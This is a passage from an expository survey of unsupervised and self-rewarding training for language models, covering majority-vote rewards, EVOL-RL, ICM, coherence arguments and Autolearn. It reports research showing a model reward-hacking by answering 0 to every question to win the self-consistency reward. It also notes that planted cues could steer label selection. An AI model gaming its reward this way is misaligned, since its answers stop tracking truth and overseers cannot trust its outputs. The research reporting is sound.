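This is a special case of the exponential formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, except that $\beta$ here is the penalty's strength, so it divides the reward instead of multiplying it. Each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by the same factor, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$.

Suppose a model names one city as the capital of Australia 40% of the time, a second city 35% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. With $\beta = 1$, and the same winner in every vote, the probabilities change like this:

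| Round | Favourite | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 whether the model's favourite answer is Canberra or Sydney, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the reward. Accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the favourite is Canberra, but falls from 35% to 4% if it is Sydney and Canberra is the runner-up.

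Real training takes one small step per vote, which moves $p$ only part of the way to $p'$. The theorem of He and colleagues covers this case under two assumptions: the same answer wins every vote, and every step raises its probability. They conclude that $p$ approaches 1 geometrically and that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most likely at the start. The lines of reasoning that lead to this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another.

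The theorem is slightly stronger than these assumptions support. A probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1, and the theorem's rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, assumes that each round is trained to completion, which real steps don't achieve. The same answer also may not win every vote. If a model gives its top two answers probabilities of 40% and 35% and votes with only eight samples, the runner-up will often win. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) accordingly treats this kind of training as a race between the leading answers.

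*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that a self-rewarding model can sharpen knowledge it already has but cannot create new information.

### Early gains, then collapse

The formula treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. He and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with the majority vote as the reward and once with the correct answers. Early in training, the model rewarded by majority vote did as well as the other on three competition tests, or better. Later its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and the majority votes matched the correct answers less and less often.

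The team then varied four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Some choices delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every setting led to it eventually. Even when they combined the choices that had helped most, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. How it failed depended on the reward:

| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
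|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | How far the probabilities at each step are from uniform | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Whether the final answer is the most common one | Slow decline |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of the tokens in the answer | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | The average entropy at each step, with a minus sign | Repetition |

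Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers because each extra token lowers the product. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Averaging the probabilities removes this advantage, but repetition raises the average because a model can easily predict a phrase it has already written several times.

He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, which goes a little beyond their evidence. In their comparison of starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from many worked solutions, kept getting mostly accurate rewards until the run ended, though it might have collapsed in a longer run. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without that training, failed by step 40.

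They turned this variation into a test of how much a model is likely to gain from training on correct answers. Models that collapse later under the majority reward tend to gain more, and comparing seven models this way took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have needed. Detecting collapse requires the correct answers, even though they present the test as needing none, because they define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%.

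### Training on one question at a time

To see what sharpening does to a single question, He and colleagues trained 25 copies of the model, each on one maths problem. They used trajectory-level entropy as the reward and checked each copy's answer when it always chose the most likely token. In 22 cases, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became surer of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The direction of change depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

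In the next experiment, the team trained the model separately on each of six other problems, for which the sample with the highest reward was mostly wrong. They then tested it on the two problems that had earlier changed from wrong to right, and both changed from wrong to right again. This was a favourable test, because the researchers already knew that sharpening could correct these two answers. But it suggests how TTRL could beat the original model's vote. If sharpening affected only the question being trained on, that vote would be the limit, but training on one question can also correct the answer to another.

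The number of training problems also affects whether the model collapses. With the majority reward and 600 steps in every run, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of a single competition was also stable. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

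The researchers also chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on every problem, and the model had learned to give wrong answers with more confidence. It still improved on two other competition tests, so training on a small set is safe only in the sense that it doesn't damage the model in general.

### When every answer is zero

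A model can also earn the majority-vote reward on every question without knowing anything, by always giving the same answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with that reward. Performance improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846, the model would reason sensibly about a problem and then answer 0. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every sample gave the same answer, so each one earned the full reward.

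This differs from the sharpening in the theorem, which ends with the model's original favourite answer to each question, because zero is unlikely to have been the favourite for the sugar problem. More likely, zero won some votes on other questions, and the updates made it more probable everywhere because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Once zero was common enough to win most votes, answering zero became the easiest way for the model to agree with itself.

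Rahman and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is also close to wireheading, because the model's answers determine the standard used to grade them. The majority reward isn't independent of the learner, even though the model can't set its reward directly.

With about 1,000 training problems, rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote brought lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training on mathematics.

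They then prepared a Llama model that had failed before, training it first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After that, the majority reward improved the model, but it did not when they removed the reasoning and kept only the final solutions. The team had selected the worked examples by checking that their final answers were correct. The later training needed no correct answers partly because the earlier training had used them, so the method has run-time independence but not independence of origin.

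### Shorter programs and more certainty

Majority votes are hard to use for programming because two correct programs can look completely different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards, including self-certainty. The researchers, two of whom had helped develop Intuitor, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those from training on real test cases.

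The model again improved early. With token-level entropy as the reward, it solved 16.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems at step 30, while the model trained on test cases solved 15.4% at step 100. After that, the models with confidence rewards levelled off or got worse. With self-certainty as the reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

The average answer also shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while training on test cases kept it at about 5,300. The model had cut out the long reasoning that hard problems need, apparently because shorter answers scored as more certain.

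Confidence was rewarded because it was somewhat informative about whether a program was correct. Training the model to raise it also made confidence less informative, because certainty rose for right and wrong programs alike and the difference between them shrank.

These results disagree with the work on mathematics about which reward is best. Self-certainty was among the slowest to fail in He and colleagues' experiments, but it did worst here. In the original Intuitor experiments, it made the larger model's answers longer. Training on a small dataset slowed the decline but did not prevent it. When Jin and colleagues used only 279 problems from the test itself, the model trained with self-certainty still fell from 16% to 10%.

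They also tested whether training on confidence could serve as a first stage before training on test cases. A model that switched after 50 steps of self-certainty training reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on test cases from the beginning. One that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%. An early switch might save some of the work of writing test cases, but it didn't produce a better model.

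### Rewarding new ways to reach the popular answer

Majority voting can also narrow the range of answers a model gives, even while its accuracy improves. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing the chance that a single answer is right with the chance that at least one of 16 is. Training with TTRL on MATH-500 raised a small Qwen model's score on that test from 67.4% to 79.3% with one attempt, but lowered it from 89.6% to 83.2% with 16. The model had become less able to find right answers by other routes. This matters for later training because a correct answer that the model no longer produces can't win a vote.

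Their method, EVOL-RL, keeps the vote and adds a reward for unusual reasoning. A separate program turns the reasoning in each answer into a list of numbers and measures how similar the answers are. The novelty of answer $i$ is

$$u_i = 1 - \big(\alpha\,\bar s_i + (1-\alpha)\,m_i\big)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the other answers on the same side of the vote, $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest answer on either side, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. A near-copy with values of 0.90 and 0.98 has a novelty of 0.06. A more original answer with values of 0.60 and 0.70 has a novelty of 0.35. The method rescales these scores from 0 to 1 within each side of the vote, to give $\tilde u_i$, and sets the reward to

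$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer agrees with the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it disagrees} \\ -1 & \text{if it has no valid final answer}\end{cases}$$

Every majority answer therefore earns at least 0.5, and no other answer earns more than −0.5.

EVOL-RL also makes two changes to the training algorithm. It adds a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied, and it relaxes the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, so that rare good answers can gain more. The researchers tested what each part contributes. These are results for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025, whose problems were not in the training data:

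| Training | Trained on AIME 2024: one attempt / 16 attempts | Trained on MATH-500: one attempt / 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% / 30.0% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% / 18.5% | 7.2% / 29.9% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% / 42.0% | 16.1% / 41.9% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 15.9% / 37.4% | 11.1% / 34.8% |
| EVOL-RL without the relaxed limit | 8.1% / 31.1% | 11.4% / 31.3% |
| EVOL-RL without the bonus for varied tokens | 6.6% / 27.8% | 14.7% / 34.3% |

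The complete method clearly prevents the loss of variety and improves accuracy, but novelty is only part of the reason. When the model trained on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward hurt performance the least of the three changes. Removing it mattered more when the model trained on MATH-500.

To support the design, Zhou and colleagues prove that a small enough bonus for variety leads to a model that gives only correct solutions and uses every distinct kind of correct solution. But the theorem assumes that the correct solutions are already known during training. EVOL-RL instead uses the vote to decide which solutions count as correct, so when the vote is wrong, the same bonus favours many different ways of reaching a wrong answer.

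In the example of the Australian capital, suppose that Sydney is the most common answer, at 40%, and that novelty scores average 0.5 for both Sydney answers and the rest. The average reward is then 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = −0.15. The most original argument for Canberra earns −0.5, which is below average, so the update makes it less likely. Its probability falls less than that of an unoriginal argument for Canberra, and Zhou and colleagues found that correct alternatives survive longer under EVOL-RL when the majority is wrong. The model therefore has more chance to switch answers, but the reward doesn't indicate whether switching would be correct.

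The novelty reward also wouldn't stop a model from always giving the same answer. A model that always answered 0 but varied its reasoning would earn between 0.5 and 1 every time. The hacked science model came close to this, since it reasoned about each problem before giving the same answer. Zhou and colleagues didn't report such a collapse, and their other changes may make it less likely.

Other researchers have tried to improve the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because keeping only the most common one discards information about the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that several such safeguards make models less likely to confirm their mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement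 Learning* (2026) checks the attempts with outside tools, which can reveal that a popular answer is false.

Developers can still get much of the early benefit if they stop in time, and Jin and colleagues recommend using confidence rewards only early in training. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall. The researchers in these studies saw the decline because they had tests with known answers. Such tests may not exist for problems that people can't check, which are a main reason for wanting these rewards.

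## Labels chosen because they cohere

A majority vote compares a model's answers to the same question, so a wrong answer that the model gives consistently will get the most votes. Researchers have also tried comparing its answers to different questions. When a model labels many statements as true or false, the *coherence* of those labels is the degree to which they are free of contradiction and each can be predicted from the others. The model could choose the most coherent labels it can find and then train on them, without a rater.

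### A statement and its denial

An early method of this kind is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers write each question in two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the activations for both. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability of truth, to make this quantity small:

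$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

Here $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to one, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second term penalizes uncertainty, so a probe that gives 0.5 to both versions scores 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 scores zero.

Consistency between a statement and its denial is too weak a requirement to pick out truth. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe can score zero with any feature that one version has and the other lacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues demonstrated this in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Canavan and colleagues recount that when the prompt described a character's opinion, CCS could sort statements by whether they agreed with the character.

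### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement. (Jiaxin Wen also led the experiment on models that mislead their human evaluators.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a pretrained model a list of claims to label true or false, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct". The score for a complete set of labels $D$ is

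$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that label when its prompt contains all the other claims with their labels. The sum, called *mutual predictability*, is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions according to simple rules that the researchers supply, for example that two different answers to a question can't both be correct. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

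Suppose a model has to label three claims:

1. Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. Sydney is the capital of Australia.
3. Australia's parliament meets in Canberra.

The only rule is that claims 1 and 2 can't both be true. The probabilities in the table are invented, $\alpha$ is 1, and the formula subtracts 2 for a contradiction because it counts each pair in both orders.

| Labels for claims 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of each label, given the other two | Mutual predictability | Cost of contradictions | Score |
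|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |
| False, true, false | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| True, true, true | 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.96 | 2 | −2.96 |
| True, false, false | 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 | −3.35 | 0 | −3.35 |

Labelling everything true gives the highest mutual predictability, because a language model that has seen "true" twice tends to predict it again. That option scores badly because it breaks the rule against contradictions. The last row doesn't break the rule, but the model gives its third label a very low probability given the first two.

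The correct labels score highest, but only narrowly. The second row gets every claim wrong and still scores well, because its labels fit together if Sydney is the capital. If the model assigned a little more probability to Sydney, those labels would score highest.

### Searching for the best set

With thousands of claims there are far too many combinations to check, so ICM builds up the labels gradually:

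1. A program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled claims that a rule connects to labelled ones, and gives it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program compares all the consistent ways to label the two claims and chooses the one with the highest score.
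4. It keeps the result if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by $d$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and decreases during the search.

At a temperature of 10, the program accepts a fall of 5 points about 61% of the time, but at a temperature of 1 it does so less than 1% of the time. The early search can therefore move away from a poor start. The program can also return to a claim and change its label. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, final accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

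They also tested the method without its rule against contradictions. It usually still worked on questions about common misconceptions, but on comparisons of chatbot answers, the search almost always ended with the same label for everything.

### Comparisons with human labels

After the search, Wen's team fine-tuned the model on the labels it had chosen and tested it on new examples. The table compares this with training on labels from other sources, and with CCS.

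| Task | ICM's labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

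The reference labels are the correct answers for every task except Alpaca, where they are human judgements. Each Alpaca training label came from one rater, while the test used the majority verdict of four. Training on the model's coherent labels led to better predictions of that verdict than training on the individual raters' labels did. This shows that ICM can filter out some of the raters' noise, but not whether it avoids a bias that most raters share, because the test still used human opinion as the standard.

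The results were so good that the researchers were suspicious, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the correct labels deleted. A co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. The pretrained models had scored only about 48 to 60% on the first three tasks when simply asked, which makes it less likely that they had memorised the answers.

Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models learned less from them. The team suspects that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's idea of the task better. This makes them easy to learn from, but it may make the mistakes harder for the model to detect later.

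The blog task was meant to represent work that people do badly but a model does well. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own reports about themselves. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the test examples, and a model prompted with human labels performed much worse than one trained on ICM's labels. This is the best evidence that choosing labels for coherence can help a model surpass the people who would otherwise teach it, though the task is narrow.

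### An assistant trained without human labels

In the most ambitious experiment, the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Together, the pairs were too long for one prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the labels and had it relabel the rest. They then trained a reward model on the final labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

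The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic had developed for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant did by an existing model's standards.

ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. Its reward model chose the better answer 79% of the time and beat one trained on 512 human labels, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels had slightly outperformed the same number of human labels. Good human labels apparently still teach a strong model something that labels chosen for coherence don't, especially in mathematics.

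ICM doesn't use raters' scores to choose labels, so it has run-time independence. It lacks independence of origin because the model's knowledge comes from human text and people specify what the labels mean. Wen's team states in a blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that the method still needs a task description or a written set of principles because it gives developers limited control over how the model turns out.

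### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. Without explaining this preference, they asked the model which poem was better. ICM chose the preferred poem no more often than chance.

No method could have identified such a private taste without examples. But the test shows that ICM finds a distinction that is already *salient* to the model, meaning prominent enough to organise its labels. The poems probably differed in other ways that the model associates with quality, and labels based on those differences could be coherent.

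A more worrying case is when the model has learned the distinction that people want, but another is more salient. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test this, along with two other difficulties that real tasks may have and standard tests often lack: training examples that are nearly all of one kind, and questions with no definite answer. They tested CCS, other probes and several prompting methods. In place of ICM, they tested a related method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples with its previous labels in the prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had earlier found, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's, so the evidence about ICM is indirect.

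### When something else is more salient than truth

In one test, the model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of its verbs by less than 2. Canavan's team thinks the character's opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model.

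Another test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political stance, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, all methods except certain combinations of many probes still produced labels that matched political stance better than accuracy. Checking the labels for coherence would not reveal that the model was sorting statements by politics.

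Such a learner can also be manipulated. Anyone who can add text to its examples could influence the labels by planting a cue, such as an opinion that is salient to the model. They would not need to cast a vote or change the scoring formula.

The tests with unbalanced examples used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Each method was scored on how reliably it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on those examples scored above 0.75. Safety work often involves this kind of imbalance, because people have plenty of ordinary behaviour to train on and few examples of the behaviour they want to catch. On maths problems, however, CCS did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but considerably worse when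 every one was right.

To test questions without a definite answer, the team mixed maths solutions with statements of political values. An ideal method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the values. None of the methods without task labels clearly did this. Their confidence was similar on both, even when they could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained a probe on easy examples with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping that what it learned would carry over to harder tasks. On the malicious commands, such a probe scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In the other, they combined the predictions of many different probes, so that one misleading feature would be less likely to decide the outcome. Both remedies helped on some tasks, as did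 using them together, but neither was reliable.

Some of the datasets are artificial, particularly the mixture of maths and politics, and the team didn't test methods that fine-tune the model. Still, the results suggest that the earlier successes depended partly on using tasks where truth was the most salient distinction. Without correct labels to compare against, developers wouldn't notice if the model's labels followed a different distinction.

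### Coherence and the world

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem, the *isolation objection* to coherentism, which is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The objection is that beliefs might fit together perfectly and still have no connection to the world, just as a novel can be coherent and entirely fictional.

Laurence BonJour replied in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that a justified system of beliefs must keep taking in observations that arise involuntarily, and must treat many of them as reliable. If the system stays coherent for a long time even though these observations could contradict it, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. This reply gives little support to ICM, because its search takes in no new observations that could contradict a coherent set of wrong labels. The model relies instead on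 observations made earlier by the people who wrote its training text.

Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) uses probability theory to ask when agreement between reports is evidence of truth. Suppose that two witnesses report the same thing independently, and that each is $L$ times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Then

$$\text{odds after both reports} = \text{odds before} \times L \times L$$

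If the odds start even and $L$ is 3, they become 9 to 1. If the second witness copied the first, only one factor of 3 counts and the odds become 3 to 1. If $L$ is 1, the witnesses are no better than guessing and their agreement changes nothing. Agreement can therefore strengthen the evidence only if the reports already provide some. Olsson also proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable.

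A model's labels all come from the same parameters, so they are not independent evidence, and their agreement does little to show that they are correct when they reflect the same misconception.

### What a proof would need

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of when coherent answers should also be accurate. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers $\pi$ as

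$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1),\dots,\pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

where $s_n$ is the $n$th question and $\pi(s_n)$ is its answer. Each answer depends only on the earlier ones, whereas in ICM each label depends on all the others. If the probabilities are consistent, the order of the questions makes no difference and $\chi$ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set.

In their example, a model assigns a 30% chance to someone taking mayonnaise with both burgers and fries, and a 17.5% chance to each of four combinations of other sauces. Mustard and "other" tie as the most likely sauces for burgers, at 35% each, and ketchup and "other" tie at 35% for fries. But mayonnaise with both is the most coherent pair of answers. Maximising coherence can therefore give different results from sharpening, which favours the most likely answer to each question separately.

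Qiu and colleagues study a learner that has $N$ examples with correct labels and chooses answers that fit them, with a penalty for incoherence. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{-4\,\chi(\pi^*) + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the set of correct answers. Take 1,000 labelled examples and $\delta = 0.05$. If the coherence of the correct answers is −10, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 77%. If it is −50, the guarantee falls to 54%, and if it is −500, the formula guarantees nothing. The truth has to be fairly coherent by the model's own probabilities before the search begins.

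They also prove that the best guarantee of a related kind comes from the probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. The theorem covers only very unlucky outcomes, and they point out that the method with the best guaranteed minimum may not be the most accurate in practice. They assume that the order of the examples makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models.

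Both results require correct labels, but ICM has none for its task. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pretraining data can replace those labels, in which case maximising coherence alone could work about as well as also fitting labelled examples. In the first version of the paper they claimed that ICM was a special case of their theory, but in the revised version they call it closely related.

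In that first version, Qiu and colleagues also considered whether the search might settle on a coherent but false set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. They answered that most such sets would score poorly because they conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, but they left open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their answer is reasonable for isolated falsehoods but weaker for errors that the pretraining text repeats consistently.

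In their main experiment, a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9% about halfway through each run, so some of the improvement was usually lost by the end. The researchers had to draw half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour to keep the answers from collapsing into a narrow pattern.

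Another of their experiments shows that answers can cohere in ways unrelated to accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 science questions and 4 questions from people in emotional distress, with its other answers in view. After about 2,000 rounds, its science answers had taken on the style of its answers to the distressed people, and it described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup that showed this effect most clearly, and that two others gave less consistent results.

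## A model that learns what surprises it if it fits what it knows

A search for coherent labels takes in no new observations that could correct it, while an agent rewarded for surprise takes in anything new, including the noise on a television. A learner might do better if it used surprise to find new material and coherence to decide how far to trust it. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) describes a method of this kind for language models. The model reads documents, picks out unexpected content, generates and answers questions about it, and updates its parameters, without a rater, a reward model or known answers.

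### From a surprising passage to an update

The first stage measures how badly the model predicts a passage. If the passage has $w$ tokens and $x_t$ is the $t$th one, its surprise is

$$S = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w} -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The method flags a passage if $S$ is above 1.65, a threshold Choi set based on the surprise of passages the model already knew. At that level, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 19%.

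In the second stage, the model writes questions about the passage and answers them. It writes more questions when the passage is more surprising. Some questions are about background facts, and others are about whether a specific mechanism could work or what would follow if the passage were true. The same model then judges each answer in a separate prompt that doesn't include the passage. One example in that prompt is a question about whether spider silk could control how crystals line up in regrowing tooth mineral. The sample answer is yes, and the sample verdict is a fail because silk lacks the atomic structure to guide the crystals.

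The process stops if an answer about a mechanism or an implication fails, but continues if an answer about background facts is wrong. The method measures how well the passage fits what the model knows by $k$, the number of answers that passed.

The third stage trains the model on the question-and-answer pairs that passed and on the passage itself. If an answer failed, the training text also includes a note beginning "The passage claims X, but I am uncertain". The method then uses $k$ to adjust a setting called $\beta_2$ in the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates:

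$$\beta_2 = 0.999\,r^k, \qquad v_t = \beta_2\,v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient and $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients. The optimiser divides each update by $\sqrt{v_t}$. With $r = 0.999$ and $k = 10$, $\beta_2$ is 0.989, so the average covers roughly the last 90 steps instead of the last 1,000.

This could weaken learning from passages that passed more checks, although Choi intends it to strengthen that learning. If the running average is 1 and a surprising passage produces a gradient of 3, the average rises to 1.008 with $\beta_2$ at 0.999 and to 1.088 with $\beta_2$ at 0.989. The second value makes the update about 4% smaller than the first. A passage that passes more checks also supplies more pairs to train on, which probably strengthens learning more reliably.

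### A falsehood, a discovery and random text

Three invented passages show how the two tests should behave. The first reports that a melatonin nasal spray shortens colds by two days by slowing the virus's replication. Assume this is false but the model knows nothing that contradicts it. The second reports that a stomach bacterium causes most ulcers. This is broadly true, but assume the model learned only from medical texts written before 1980, which blamed ulcers on acid and stress and held that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. The third is a string of random tokens.

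| Passage | Surprise test | Consistency test, if it works as intended | What a good learner would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible falsehood | Admit | Admit | Reject |
| True finding that contradicts accepted belief | Admit | Reject, or admit only in part | Admit |
| Random text | Admit | Reject | Reject |

Together, the tests handle only the random text correctly. Surprise doesn't distinguish a discovery from a made-up claim, since both are new to the model. The consistency test can only compare a claim with what the model already knows. That knowledge doesn't contradict the made-up claim about the nasal spray, and it wrongly contradicts the discovery about the bacterium.

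Even the random text could cause trouble, though Choi didn't test it. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, uniformly random text has an average surprise of at least $\log 150{,}000 \approx 11.9$, more than five times that of the passages Choi's method flagged. The model would therefore write over five times as many questions about noise as about a real discovery. Because the judge doesn't see the passage, it might pass sensible answers to whatever general questions the model wrote. The method records how much the surprise falls between the first and last thirds of a passage, which could help identify noise, but no later stage uses that number.

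### What the checks admitted

Choi did test plausible falsehoods. The main experiment used Qwen3-14B and 60 natural-science passages. Twenty covered things the model knew, 20 reported real discoveries made after its training data ended, and 20 were falsehoods, created by swapping a mechanism or exaggerating a number, for example.

The surprise test worked as intended. The known passages averaged 1.25 and the others about 2.2, so the method flagged all 40 unfamiliar passages and none of the known ones. Discoveries and falsehoods had almost the same surprise, which left the consistency test to tell them apart. These are the results, without one falsehood that overlapped with a known passage:

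| Result | Discoveries | Falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at least one check | 20 of 20 | 19 of 19 |
| Passed every check | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Average share of checks passed | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Olsson's formula for witnesses shows that this helps little. A discovery was only 1.02 times as likely as a falsehood to pass every check (0.70/0.684). If a passage starts with an even chance of being true, passing every check raises that chance to 50.6%. The sample is small, so the real ratio could be higher, but the experiment gives no sign that the checks are a useful filter.

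Part of the problem may be that the judge assesses the answer instead of the passage. If a passage describes something impossible and the model answers "No, that can't happen", the answer passes and $k$ rises, even though the model has contradicted the passage. Choi notes that the model often answers from its earlier training without really testing the passage's claims. The checks were also unstable. A passage about language models in chemistry passed one check out of two in one run and 18 out of 18 in another.

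The experiment is weaker evidence about the ulcer case, because Choi chose the discoveries for being new, not for contradicting accepted belief. Still, the checks stopped partway on six of the 20, so they can hold back a true finding. Choi acknowledges that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will approve errors that match them. It would also miss a passage in which every mechanism is correct but the overall conclusion is false. Choi suggests having several models check one another in such cases.

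### What the model learned

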